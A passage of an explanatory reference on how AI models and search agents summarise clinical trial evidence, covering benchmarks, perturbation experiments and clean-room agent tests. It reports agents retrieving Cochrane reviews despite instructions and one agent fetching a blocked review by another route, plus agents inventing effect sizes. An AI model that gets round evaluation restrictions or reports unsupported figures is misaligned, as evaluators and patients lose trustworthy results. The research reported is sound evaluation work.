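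The prompt changed what the model could read as well as asking it to appraise the studies, so the result doesn't show that appraisal itself makes a model worse. In the ordinary set-up, DeepSeek V3 could usually read all the articles together, but with this prompt it had only its own short summaries, which may have left out the numbers needed for pooling. GPT-3 lost participant numbers in this way when Shaib and colleagues had it summarise abstracts first. The table of grades also does little to separate good trials from poor ones, because it ranks studies mainly by design and most studies in a review of treatments are randomised trials. None of the experiments tested an appraisal prompt while still giving the model all the articles.

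Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick, a large Meta model, from 44.8% to 63.2%, slightly above DeepSeek V3's best score, but lowered DeepSeek V3 to 57.5%. Maverick had often failed to answer in the right format, so the examples may have helped mostly by showing it the format.

### MedMeta: writing the conclusion

In MedMeta, by Ha and colleagues, the model must write the conclusion of a meta-analysis instead of choosing from a list. The 81 meta-analyses date from 2018 to 2025, cover 24 specialties and include 2,250 studies, an average of 28 each, so many are larger than the reviews in MedEvidence. They come from PubMed generally rather than Cochrane, so the quality of the reference conclusions probably varies more.

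Ha and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate how well a reader could have reached each published conclusion from the abstracts of its studies. The model rated each conclusion three times, and the researchers kept only meta-analyses with an average above 4 out of 5, which cut the pool from 1,463 to 187. They then sampled from these to balance the years. This filter favours conclusions that a language model can easily connect with the abstracts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the models they tested.

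In the first of several conditions, the model received only the title of the meta-analysis. In the second, it still had no studies, but it broke the topic into questions, answered them from memory, drafted a conclusion and revised it. In the third, it received the abstracts of all the included studies. A panel of three model judges, whose reliability is discussed in the previous section, scored each conclusion from 0 to 5 against the published one. A score of 3 means the main findings match but details are missing, and a score of 2 means the model's conclusion misrepresents the core message.

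| Model | Title only | From memory, in steps | With all the abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.10 | 2.90 | 3.16 |
| o4-mini | 2.00 | 2.70 | 2.79 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.70 | 2.27 | 2.72 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning switched on | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.56 |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 1.80 | 2.17 | 2.72 |
| Gemma 27B | 1.60 | 1.77 | 2.58 |

The margin of error in the last two columns is about 0.2. The highest score in the study, 3.17, came from a further condition in which Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find the relevant abstracts among 25,000, most of them unrelated. The difference from 3.16 is negligible, so having to find the abstracts did not limit this model's score.

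Ha and colleagues stress that every model did better with the abstracts than from memory, but the gain was 0.81 points for Gemma, 0.26 for Gemini and only 0.09 for o4-mini. The two strongest models could write nearly as good a conclusion without the abstracts. They may have known the field, or even the meta-analysis itself, since many of the 81 meta-analyses appeared before the models' training ended. The judges may also give two or three points to any plausible general statement about a treatment, whatever the evidence was.

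The medical model MedGemma scored 0.40 points higher than Gemma, the general model it comes from, when both worked from memory. When both were given the abstracts, the gap shrank to 0.14, which could be chance. Together with the results from MedEvidence, this suggests that medical training adds knowledge rather than skill in synthesis. Qwen3's reasoning mode did not help either.

The wording of the prompt may have lowered the scores. The prompt instructed the model to look for "central, affirmative findings" and key definitive statements, and only later to add essential caveats. When a meta-analysis reached an uncertain conclusion, those instructions favoured the wrong answer.

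### Where newer models stand

Nobody seems to have published results on MedEvidence or MedMeta for the leading models of late 2026. Much stronger models have come out since DeepSeek V3, so 62.4% is best read as a 2025 result. Two related tests include newer models, but neither uses the same task.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* reports that GPT-5, without any studies to read, correctly answered 67.8% of questions drawn from about 8,500 Cochrane abstracts. This is higher than the 62.4% on MedEvidence, but the only possible answers were "yes", "no" and "no evidence", and "yes" was correct for 61% of the questions. Always answering "yes" would have done about as well as GPT-4o-mini, which scored 60.3%. GPT-5 did worst on questions where the reviewers had found no adequate evidence. It recognised 37% of these cases, and its "no evidence" answers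 were right 30% of the time.

Its accuracy was also higher for better-known reviews, rising from 59% for those with fewer than ten citations to 79% for those with more than a hundred. This is a good reason not to treat answers from memory as evidence that a model can synthesise studies.

GPT-5's accuracy reached 93% when the prompt included the review's own abstract, but the model then only had to read the reviewers' conclusion, not reach it. With up to three other abstracts from a PubMed search, its accuracy was 75%. Both figures are estimates based on a sample of the questions that GPT-5 had previously got wrong, on the assumption that it would have kept all its correct answers. GPT-5 corrected 23% of the wrong answers with the PubMed abstracts and 10% with random abstracts, so part of the improvement is noise. The real gain from searching was probably only a few percentage points.

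*Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of late-2026 models. It tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on 3,602 questions, with two to four abstracts per question. An AI agent sorted the questions by whether the abstracts agreed, differed only because of the conditions studied, truly conflicted, or failed to address the question, and the researchers kept only questions whose category two reviewers both confirmed. In one version of the test, the researchers also told the models which category applied and how to handle it.

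With this help, 84% to 96% of a model's conclusions matched the reference when the abstracts agreed. When the abstracts did not address the question, GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash almost always gave the expected answer that the evidence was missing, but the prompt already contained that information. When the eight models had to classify the abstracts themselves, they recognised such cases 77% of the time on average. When the abstracts conflicted, only 4% to 34% of a model's conclusions matched the reference. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored highest, and GPT-6.1 Terra scored 19%.

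In 69% of the failures on conflicting abstracts, the model did not commit to a main conclusion. This seems to contradict MedEvidence, in which models were too reluctant to say that an effect was uncertain. The answer format may explain the difference. A model that has to choose one label tends to choose a definite one, while a model that writes freely can describe both sides and stop there, in both cases without weighing the studies.

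In a question about a gene variant and bowel cancer, Gemini 3.6 Flash relied on a meta-analysis among the abstracts. A smaller model, Qwen3.6, failed to do this and listed the opposing studies without reaching a conclusion. When a randomised trial contradicted preliminary evidence, models often made the mistake of mentioning the trial's result only as a limitation.

In other cases, hedging looks reasonable. One test question is about how ANP, a hormone from the heart, affects renin, an enzyme from the kidney. Some studies in rats found that ANP stimulates renin, and others found that it inhibits renin. The reference answer is inhibition. A Cochrane reviewer with evidence like this might well write that the effect is very uncertain, which would be marked wrong.

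The reference answers also warrant some caution. A language model drafted the candidate answers, and a formula ranked them by adding up the studies for and against, with almost the same starting weight for every study. The reviewers then checked the proposed answer against the abstracts and confirmed or rejected it, which is less demanding than reaching a conclusion independently. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other answers to the contested questions can have some support. When Gemini 3.6 Flash failed, 42% of its answers were conclusions that one of the supplied studies supported.

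The results also probably understate what current models can do, because Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-6.1 Terra with reasoning switched off and Gemini 3.6 Flash at its minimal level. Most of the questions are about genes, drugs and disease mechanisms, where there is seldom a pooled effect to calculate.

Running MedEvidence again on current models would be cheap because the questions and answers are public. But they have been public since May 2025, so newer models may have seen them in training. Researchers would also need to test the models without giving them the studies, to find out how much of any improvement comes from memorised answers.

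## Experiments that change the studies the model is given

MedEvidence and MedMeta give a model a fixed set of studies, so a wrong answer could have many causes. If researchers change only one feature of the studies, they can trace a change in the conclusion to that feature. They often also know, without asking an expert, how the conclusion should change.

### Shuffling and removing trials

In 2023, DeYoung and colleagues ran early experiments of this kind to test their idea that a summary should convey a weighted mean of its inputs. They used Cochrane reviews to test GPT-4 and several smaller models, most of which they trained on the task. They gave GPT-4 the trial reports, one worked example and an instruction to draft the review's conclusions.

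They classified the summaries with RobotReviewer, a program that detects whether a text reports a significant effect of the treatment, and compared each classification with the p-value of the review's meta-analysis. RobotReviewer matched the meta-analysis for 68.6% of the reviewers' own conclusions. Some mismatches are the program's errors, and others occur because reviewers have good reasons not to call an effect significant, for instance when the evidence is poor.

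The 68.6% accuracy is no better than a program would get by always answering "no significant effect", because only 31.4% of the meta-analyses in the development set, the 360 reviews on which the researchers compared the models, found a significant effect. The researchers therefore also reported a macro-averaged F1, the average of the F1 scores for "significant" and "not significant". The same program would get a macro-averaged F1 of about 0.41.

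| Text that RobotReviewer classified | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewers' own conclusions | 68.6% | 0.577 |
| Always "no significant effect" (calculated) | 68.6% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, with all the trials | 64.0% | 0.628 |
| GPT-4, after the researchers removed trials | 53.0% | 0.511 |

GPT-4 had a higher F1 than the reviewers, but this probably does not mean it was better at synthesis. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that it scored well because its summaries opened with a blunt statement of whether the treatment worked, which is easy for a program to classify.

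In the shuffling test, the researchers put the trials of each review in a hundred random orders and generated a summary for each order. For GPT-4, they used only ten orders and a hundred reviews to save money. A sound synthesis would give the same answer whatever the order. Most models switched between "significant" and "not significant" for some reviews, though GPT-4 did so less than most. PlanSum, an older summarisation system, was also steady, but its accuracy of 68.3% and F1 of 0.414 are almost the same as those of a program that always answers "no", which would pass the shuffling test without synthesising anything.

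The researchers tested for this opposite failure by removing trials from 139 reviews whose trials conflicted. They sorted the trials by weighted effect and removed enough of them to turn a significant pooled result into a non-significant one, or the reverse. A sound summary would change with the pooled result, but GPT-4's summaries matched the new result 53% of the time, little better than chance.

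This result is weaker evidence than it seems. GPT-4's accuracies are reported as whole percentages, so they probably come from about a hundred reviews, which gives each a margin of error of nine or ten points. The fall from 64% to 53% could be chance, and reviews with conflicting trials are harder anyway. Nobody asked reviewers to write new conclusions for the reduced sets of trials, so there is no human result for comparison.

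The same experiment on film reviews gave a clearer result. The researchers compared how favourable each summary was with the critics' verdict. With all the reviews, the correlation was 0.90 for GPT-4 and 0.84 for summaries written by Rotten Tomatoes staff. When the researchers deleted some of the positive or negative reviews, GPT-4's correlation with the remaining reviews was only 0.68. The correlations for the models they had trained barely changed, with PRIMERA's, for instance, going from 0.78 to 0.76. GPT-4 may have known the films' reputations, which would fit the researchers' suggestion that memorisation played a part. The prompt also asked GPT-4 for an "opinionated summary", which may have led it to take sides when the remaining reviews were mixed.

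### Choosing among several summaries, or giving none

DeYoung and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs no change to the model itself:

1. The model writes five different summaries of the same trials.
2. RobotReviewer labels each trial report as significant or not, and the majority label becomes the expected result.
3. RobotReviewer labels the five summaries, and the procedure returns the most probable one that matches the expected result.
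4. If none of them matches, the system abstains, meaning that it gives no summary.

For GPT-4, this raised F1 from 0.628 to 0.653 and left accuracy at 64.0%. The system abstained on 45% of the reviews, so users would have lost nearly half the summaries with almost no improvement in the rest.

The majority vote in step 2 is a form of vote counting. The researchers also tried replacing the vote with the true result of the meta-analysis. For 41% of the reviews, none of GPT-4's five summaries matched that result, compared with 12% to 25% for the smaller models. The smaller models' summaries came from a method that forces them to differ from one another. GPT-4's were ordinary repeated answers and were probably more alike, so there was less to choose from.

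The procedure also relies on RobotReviewer to label both the trials and the summaries. A system built today could instead extract the risk ratios, pool them with an ordinary statistical program and check the summary against the pooled result.

### Order and weight in newer models

The order of inputs still affects newer models' answers. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) tested six open-weight models on 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with two web pages that contradicted each other. Reversing the order of the pages changed 11.4% to 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. Every model was more accurate when the correct page came first, with an average accuracy of 82.5%, compared with 71.4% when it came second.

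The models were small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and the pages were consumer websites, including one that promoted vaping as harmless. Trial reports look much more alike than these pages do, so the effect may be a different size for them. The newest model, Qwen3.5-9B, was also the steadiest, with 83.6% and 81.5%.

Han and colleagues also tested a more recent form of abstaining, in which the model answers only the questions on which it seems most reliable. A second program, trained to recognise confident mistakes, helps to choose those questions. When the incorrect page came first and the model answered half the questions, accuracy was 10.4 points higher than when the model's own confidence decided which questions to answer. But the researchers trained a separate program for each arrangement of pages, and a program trained across arrangements was worse at finding mistakes than the model's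 confidence alone. The method is not ready for practical use, because a real user does not know whether the first document is the wrong one.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested two stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on laboratory and genetic findings. Each model reads a hypothesis, such as that a certain drug raises the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. It then sees up to 16 related results, one at a time, and after each one gives the probability that the hypothesis is true.

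The models usually changed their probabilities in the right direction, raising them after supporting results, lowering them after contrary ones and changing them little after inconclusive ones. But the changes were larger than the results justified, and they depended on the order of the results. In the drug experiments, the models gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work in the same way, and too much to broad summaries of activity across all genes. Their final probabilities were no more accurate than answering 50% every time, because they were generally too low. The models were better at ranking hypotheses, and gave a true one a higher probability than a false one about three times in four.

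Igoe and colleagues then trained a smaller open model with a score that rewards accurate probabilities, and it did better than both. This suggests that models can learn to weigh results better, at least within a field. When they left one of their three fields out of the training, the model's probabilities in that field were still on the right scale, but it ranked the hypotheses much worse.

### Abstracts with reversed findings

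In one condition of MedMeta, Ha and colleagues had a language model rewrite the abstracts of the original studies to report opposite findings, then had the tested models write conclusions from them. These conclusions scored between 0.98 and 1.19 out of 5 when judged against the published ones, compared with 2.55 to 3.16 when the models received the real abstracts. They also scored lower than conclusions written from the title alone (1.30 to 2.10), so the models had followed the false abstracts over correct prior knowledge. Ha and colleagues call the models "obedient synthesizers rather than critical reasoners" and regard this as a serious weakness.

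The models may not have made an error. The abstracts were reversed under instructions to make the new findings plausible and leave the methods unchanged, so each one looked like an ordinary report, and all of them were wrong in the same direction. The models were told to rely strictly on the abstracts and add no outside knowledge when writing the conclusion, so a model that rejected the findings would have disobeyed. The conclusions were supported, in the sense used throughout this reference, by the studies the models received.

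The scoring also penalises models for summarising the reversed studies faithfully. On the judges' scale, 0 means that a conclusion contradicts the published one and 1 that it is substantially different, so a faithful summary of reversed studies ought to score 0 or 1. The experiment does show that models use the studies they are given.

If ten trials all found that a standard drug makes patients worse, a reviewer who knew the field would suspect an error or fraud and investigate. The most useful answer would report what the trials found and add that it contradicts what doctors already know. MedMeta's instructions ruled out such a remark, so the experiment cannot show whether the models would have made it if asked.

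A more common kind of false input is a paper that a journal has retracted, for example because its data were wrong. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open-weight models about 161 high-profile retracted articles, giving them only each article's title and abstract. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models wrongly answered that the article had not been retracted. They rarely made the opposite mistake, wrongly identifying only 28 of 34,070 sound articles as retracted. A model's memory is therefore a poor way to detect retracted trials. A system that checks each paper against an online record of retractions would do much better.

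### Trials of treatments that make no sense

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, changed the name of the treatment but not the results. They used 203 MedEvidence questions, excluding those that reviewers had answered "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data". They made four versions of each question and its trial reports, replacing the treatment with an invented word such as "blirbex", an unrelated medicine, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a poison or illegal drug. Nine models answered the questions from the altered reports.

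A careful reader would treat these replacements differently. New drugs have unfamiliar names, so a model should accept blirbex and report the results. If a trial reports that patients improved after a large dose of mustard gas, the model should give a warning or at least express doubt. The researchers measured how often a model still gave the original answer and how often it chose "uncertain".

Without the trial reports, the models were more likely to choose "uncertain" for the strange treatments. With the reports, they answered much as they had for the real treatments, and the type of replacement made little difference. Even when prompted to be sceptical, the models chose "uncertain" only slightly more often for the replacements than for the real treatments, with an average difference below 13 percentage points for every model. The larger models and the medical model did no better.

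The models' written reasoning sometimes showed doubt. One model wrote that cocaine would not be part of HIV treatment, and another wrote that a "SIM card" must be some flat, possibly absorbable material. When the treatment was a poison, up to 80% of the answers showed no sign that anything was wrong. Having another model flag implausible evidence helped slightly, as did having the model answer from memory before reading the trials.

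Mo and colleagues say they do not know where faithfulness to the evidence should give way to common sense. A treatment's name is not always enough to rule it out, because doctors use some poisons, such as arsenic trioxide for a type of leukaemia. But the models almost never let common sense override the evidence. A confident summary of trials of a toxic dose would be dangerous in a tool that patients use, whatever the instructions were.

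The invented words also test whether a drug's reputation outweighs the trials in the prompt. If it did, replacing a familiar name with blirbex should have changed the answers a good deal, and it did not. However, a model could still have recognised a famous trial from its doses, patients and numbers, which stayed the same.

Prior knowledge may matter more when the evidence is divided. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave models an average of nine web passages on each of 1,635 disputed questions, with about as many arguing for "yes" as for "no". The models changed their initial answer on only 10% to 22% of the questions. Keeping an answer is often reasonable when the evidence is balanced, but it also means that a model's prior belief can determine its conclusion.

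### The same results in more favourable words

Investigators sometimes describe a disappointing trial so that the treatment looks better than the results justify, which researchers call spin. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, cite an earlier finding that about 60% of abstracts of trials with a non-significant main result contained spin. To measure how spin affects models, they used 30 abstracts of cancer trials, each in its original form with spin and in a version that other researchers had rewritten without it. All the trials had non-significant main results, and generic labels such as "treatment A" replaced the drugs' names.

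In one trial, treatment A did not significantly delay the growth of breast cancer (hazard ratio 0.92, 0.74 to 1.14). The original abstract concluded that it was "at least as effective" as the other drug and was an additional option for patients, while the rewritten abstract concluded that it was "not more effective".

The researchers asked 22 models to rate from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Cancer experts in the earlier study had rated the benefit 0.71 points higher on average when the abstract contained spin, and every model showed a larger difference. The models also kept the spin when they rewrote the abstracts in plain language. Three models then rated these summaries, and scored the ones based on abstracts with spin 2.5 to 4.3 points higher than the rest.

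Many of the models could recognise spin when asked directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97% of the abstracts correctly, and the models averaged 67%, where guessing would give 50%. But spin swayed even the models that were good at recognising it, and it took explicit prompting about spin to reduce the effect.

Part of the difference may be justified. The rewritten abstract of the breast cancer trial also omitted some favourable secondary results and added others that showed no benefit, so a careful reader would rate it somewhat lower. But this applies to the experts too, so it does not explain why the models' ratings changed more than theirs. The experiment used single abstracts and models from 2024 or earlier. If current models react the same way, a summary of ten trials would carry over the investigators' optimism from each one.

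### Several reports of one trial

Large trials often produce several papers, such as a main report followed by analyses of subgroups or later years. In the cholera review, 12 reports described five trials. Cochrane reviewers link reports of the same trial so that each trial counts once.

Counting a trial twice makes the evidence look more certain than it is. Pooling the two invented stroke trials turned two non-significant results into a significant one. If the second paper were another report of the first trial, the calculation would give the same figures, but the correct interval would still be that of a single trial, 0.55 to 1.02.

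Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested whether models make this mistake. One case uses the claim that erenumab, a migraine drug, reduces the frequency of migraine. The model first reads the main report of a trial called STRIVE. The researchers then add either a later analysis of the same trial or the report of a separate trial, ARISE, which provides independent support.

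When they asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 which of the two papers came from an independent trial, it answered correctly in all ten attempts, and it did equally well in two similar cases about asthma and kidney disease. In separate sessions, they gave it one added paper at a time and asked it to assess the combined evidence. In all three cases, it marked the second paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all five attempts. It handled exact repeats correctly in all 45 attempts across nine cases, so the error occurred only when the same trial appeared in a different paper.

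In two further cases, telling GPT-5.5 to group the evidence by trial, with the trials' identifiers shown, reduced its errors from four in five attempts to none. The model still counted the trials that really were independent. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, made the error every time even with the instruction.

GPT-5.5 also handled some cases as a reviewer would want. In three, it ignored the added paper's favourable result because the paper concerned the wrong patients or situation. In three others, it identified a conflict between a new trial and the earlier evidence.

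The evidence on double counting is narrow. The result for GPT-5.5 comes from three cases, plus the two used to test the instruction, because the five attempts on each case repeat the same question. Krishna and colleagues scored a label in the model's output, not its verdict on the claim, and the model may sometimes have used "independent corroboration" simply to mean another paper. They did not measure how much double counting raises the certainty of a written conclusion.

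Naphade found a related effect with repetition. When every passage opposed a model's initial answer, several paraphrases of a single passage changed the answer on 70% to 77% of questions, and different passages changed it on 63% to 68%. Different passages should carry more weight than paraphrases of one. But when different passages did change an answer, it took an average of only 1.3 to 1.5 of them, compared with 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases, so the results don't show that models simply prefer repetition.

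Models are also poor at identifying which documents influenced their answers. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which passage would change its answer most if removed, then removed each passage in turn to check. The model was right on 26% of the questions, so readers cannot rely on a model's own account of how it weighed the trials.

### Which explanations the experiments favour

These experiments give more support to incorrect weighting of studies than to any other explanation for the gap between model summaries and expert reviews. A document's place in the prompt, the investigators' choice of words and a second paper from the same trial all influenced the model's answers more than they should have. Missing information cannot explain the effects of order, because the model received the same documents both times. Nor can a faulty reference conclusion, because the test only compares a model's answers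 with each other.

The experiments also help explain why summaries sound too certain. Spin makes single trials look more favourable, and double counting makes a few trials look like many. GPT-5.5 stopped double counting when the researchers told it to group papers by trial, and labelling the spin reduced its effect on other models. At least some of the overconfidence may therefore come from prompts that don't mention these problems. Better prompts do not always help, though, as some small models did not follow the grouping instruction.

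Prior knowledge seems to matter less than suggested by the tests in which models were given no studies, at least when the studies agree. Models followed reversed abstracts and trials of invented drugs regardless of what they already knew. Prior knowledge is still a plausible reason for summaries to differ from expert reviews when trials conflict, which is also when reviews are most needed.

Whether models merely repeat their inputs is harder to judge. When all the abstracts are reversed, a model that copies one of them reaches the same conclusion as a model that pools them all. Removing trials can distinguish copying from pooling, but DeYoung and colleagues used a weak automatic reader and models that are now old. More direct tests of weighting and pooling would swap the participant numbers of a large and a small trial, or give a model one inconclusive trial and then two, but none of these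 experiments did either.

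## Tests and audits of systems that search for the evidence themselves

Doctors and patients rarely give a model a complete set of trials. They type a question, and a system such as Deep Research or OpenEvidence searches for sources, reads some of them and writes an answer. Testing these systems raises a problem that MedEvidence and MedMeta did not have, because the review that supplies the reference conclusion is usually on the web too. A system asked about cholera vaccines can find the Cochrane review and reword its conclusions. That serves the user well, but the score then reflects searching and paraphrasing more than the ability to combine trials.

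Jung and colleagues told their agents (models that use tools such as web search over many steps) not to rely on Cochrane reviews, but agents still retrieved the review that contained the answer.

### Keeping the answer out of reach

In a clean-room test, researchers keep a searching system from finding the review that holds the answer. Jung and colleagues put a filter between the agent and its three tools: a Google search, a search of open-access papers and a page reader. The filter removes a search result if:

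- it comes from the Cochrane Library's website
- its title contains "cochrane" or matches the title of the review
- it appeared after the review, since later articles may repeat the review's conclusion

It also blocks any web page whose text contains "cochrane" or the review's title. For the systems that regularly searched Google, the filter intervened in 49.6% to 81.8% of searches.

The researchers checked 150 tool outputs by hand and found that the filter had caught about 97% of the leaks, including every copy of the reviews themselves. About 93% of what it removed was a leak. The leaks it missed were indirect, such as news coverage of a review.

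Agents can also reach a published review by routes that nobody planned for. DeepSeek-V4-Pro recalled the identifier of one review and used the page reader to request the article directly from Europe PMC, a database of medical papers. The researchers blocked that route, but others are harder to block. For example, Cochrane updates its reviews, and an earlier version with a different title can pass the filter. Jung and colleagues accept this to some extent, because human reviewers updating a review also start from the previous version.

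The filter also stops the page reader from opening the many meta-analyses by other groups that mention Cochrane, if only to cite its handbook. A lower score in the clean room is therefore not purely the result of hiding the review itself, though losing these other papers probably matters less, because the filter blocked at most 7.3% of page requests.

*EvidenceAgentBench* filters evidence by the date of the reviewers' search rather than the date their review was published, and also hides the whole Cochrane database. The Cochrane reviewers of cholera vaccines, for example, searched up to February 2023 and published in 2024. If the filter used the publication date, an agent could find a trial from late 2023 that the reviewers never saw, reach a different conclusion for good reason and lose marks.

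### Scores with and without the review

Jung and colleagues used 268 Cochrane reviews published after January 2025, when the newest main model's training data ended. The systems had to answer each review's question in one paragraph. Three general models answered from memory, then with free use of the tools, and then in the clean room. Five other systems, which always search, took only the last two tests. The table gives average F1 scores. The reviewers' own conclusions score 0.95 on the same measure.

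| System | From memory | Free search | Clean room |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research (OpenAI) | – | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| o4-mini-deep-research (OpenAI) | – | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| sonar-deep-research (Perplexity), 100 questions | – | 0.351 | 0.237 |
| sonar-reasoning-pro (Perplexity) | – | 0.392 | 0.220 |
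| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| DR Tulu (Ai2, open) | – | 0.175 | 0.145 |

Hiding the review lowered every score, by between 0.020 and 0.172. The systems that did well with unrestricted search generally lost the most, which suggests that they had been reading the answer in the review. The two Perplexity scores are less certain because those systems use the company's own search. The researchers could only limit it to results published before the review and give it a list of up to 20 addresses to avoid.

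In the clean room, where the review was unavailable, the three general models had no higher F1 scores with tools than from memory. For two of them, recall rose but precision fell. Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered 33% of the reviewers' facts after searching, up from 27% from memory, and GPT-5.1 covered 41%, up from 38%. Both also wrote longer answers, which tends to lower precision. Gemini 3 Pro got worse on both recall and precision.

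Almost nine in ten of the reviews were about the effects of treatments. Every system except DR Tulu scored lower on these than on the remaining reviews, which covered topics such as prognosis. Jung and colleagues suggest that treatment reviews are harder because the system has to combine effect estimates from several trials. Medical specialty made little difference to most systems' scores.

### Newer models

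Newer models did better on the same test, though most only slightly. Four open-weight models scored between 0.338 and 0.469 with free search and between 0.248 and 0.326 in the clean room. Their developers have not published training cutoff dates, so these models may have seen some of the reviews in training.

In a run from September 2026, seven recent models answered questions from 185 reviews in the clean room. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411. The other six, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored between 0.299 and 0.324, below the 0.337 that o3-deep-research scored in the main run.

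The 185 reviews date from July 2025 to September 2026 and are a different set from the 268, so 0.411 and 0.337 are not strictly comparable. In a rough check, Kimi K3 scored 0.308 on 100 of the older questions and 0.323 on the newer ones, so the two sets are probably about equally hard and GPT-6.1 Sol's improvement is probably real. But its lead comes from precision (0.440, against at most 0.329 for the others). It covered 45% of the reviewers' facts, compared with 48% for Claude Opus 5.5. Leaving out true but additional details would raise a model's precision without making it better at synthesis.

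Each month, Princeton University's *SciConBench* dashboard tests the latest model from each of seven laboratories, along with three fixed comparison models, in the clean room. Every model answers a fixed core set of questions, so that scores from different months can be compared, and groups of questions from newly published reviews, which are less likely to be in the training data.

### How the answers contradicted the reviews

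Depending on the system and the setting, 44.8% to 84.0% of the conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the Cochrane review. Some of these are errors by the model judge, because a small error rate per fact adds up over a long answer. Longer answers are also more likely to contain a real contradiction. In the clean room, 44.8% of DR Tulu's conclusions contradicted the review, compared with 80.6% of GPT-5.1's, but DR Tulu wrote about 16 facts per answer and GPT-5.1 about 53. The share of individual facts that contradicted the review was similar, at 5.3% for DR Tulu and 4.5% for GPT-5.1.

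The doctors who labelled the sample facts had instructions to count a fact as contradicted if it overstated or overgeneralised the review's finding, so a fact that omits a "may" can get the same label as one that reverses an effect.

Jung and colleagues read 30 conclusions to see what typically went wrong and described three kinds of error, one of which is a wrong direction of effect. For example, a review of bleeding in the upper part of the brain found that surgery to remove the clot may improve patients' recovery and may reduce deaths. With free search, o3-deep-research wrote that large trials and meta-analyses had found no statistically significant improvement from early open surgery. This is not a clear reversal, because the model's sentence covers only one type of operation and the review's covers clot removal in general, so they could both be true. But the model's sentence is a misleading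 answer to the review's question, and like vote counting it treats the lack of a significant result as the finding.

The second kind of error concerns certainty. Gemini 3 Pro called the DASH diet, an eating plan for people at risk of heart disease, "a powerful intervention" and cited high-quality evidence that it reduces both risk factors and the disease. The Cochrane reviewers found the effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive and rated the certainty of the evidence low to very low. The model grouped risk factors with illness, but good evidence that the diet reduces risk factors does not establish that it prevents illness.

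The third is a loss of detail. Reviewers reported that programmes for children under ten with obesity may slightly improve quality of life. Perplexity's sonar-reasoning-pro wrote that the programmes produce modest reductions in weight and consistently improve activity, diet and knowledge. The answer reads well but gives one confident judgement on outcomes that reviewers would have rated separately.

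The researchers also read 20 randomly chosen logs, which record an agent's searches and sources as well as its answer. In 18, the agent made an error in synthesising the evidence. Some agents claimed that the treatment works when the evidence was "insufficient" or "very uncertain", even after retrieving the Cochrane review itself. Others gave precise effect sizes that none of their sources contained. In six logs, the agent searched badly or chose poor sources, for instance by reading old studies when newer and better ones were available.

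With only 20 logs, the true share of synthesis errors could be anywhere from about 70% to almost all. Search errors may also be undercounted, because a reader can see an overstated conclusion in the log but can only spot a missing trial by comparing the log with the review's list of included studies. The logs are good evidence that better search alone would not fix these systems, but weaker evidence that search is rarely at fault.

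### Four agents that answer well when they find the review

*EvidenceAgentBench*, published in November 2026, tests smaller systems on narrower questions. Its 65 questions come from 50 Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026, and each concerns one comparison and one outcome. Four open-weight agents running on a laptop searched PubMed and Europe PMC and read abstracts. They answered every question three times in the open condition, where they could find the review, and 40 of the questions once in the clean room.

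The criteria give most weight to the direction of the effect, the estimate, the certainty level and the citations. They do not penalise additional true details, so these scores are not comparable with the F1 scores above.

| Agent | Review findable, 65 questions | Clean room, 40 questions | Clean-room answers submitted | Clean-room score, submitted answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 0.895 | 0.432 | 27 | 0.640 |
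| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 0.888 | 0.570 | 39 | 0.584 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.876 | 0.434 | 31 | 0.560 |
| Ornith 1.5 | 0.839 | 0.320 | 20 | 0.621 |

In the open condition, the agents retrieved the review in 83% to 87% of attempts, and whether they read it made the largest difference. Among answers by agents that had read the review, 2.3% failed (scored below 0.6), all because of citation penalties, compared with 29.8% among answers by agents that never retrieved it. In one case, Qwen3.8 found a 2020 Cochrane review marked in its record as replaced by newer ones, but did not look for them. It reported low certainty, whereas the current review has high-certainty evidence of no difference.

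An earlier version of a review can mislead an agent, but it can also help. Every agent scored 0.03 to 0.15 higher on questions where an earlier version had reached the same conclusion than on questions with no earlier version. The agents may have found the old version or remembered it, and either would make them look better at handling new evidence than they are.

Even agents that had read the review worded its finding too strongly in 114 of 639 answers (18%). This was more common where GRADE calls for hedged wording. Agents failed to match their wording to the certainty of the evidence in 48% of answers about low-certainty evidence and 10% of answers about high-certainty evidence.

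Some of these failures are less serious than they sound, because in 92% of the attempts that lost the mark for wording, the agent had named a certainty level within one step of the reviewers' rating. The cholera reviewers did much the same with their two-year finding for Shanchol. But a reader who remembers only the main sentence will miss the rating, which is riskier when the rating is low.

Almost half of the statements that were too strong reported little or no difference without a hedge. The benchmark's author leaves it to physicians to decide whether these should lose the mark. The standard GRADE sentences use "may" when low-certainty evidence points to little or no difference, and leaving it out could lead a reader to give up on a treatment that nobody has tested properly.

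### Agents that ran out of time

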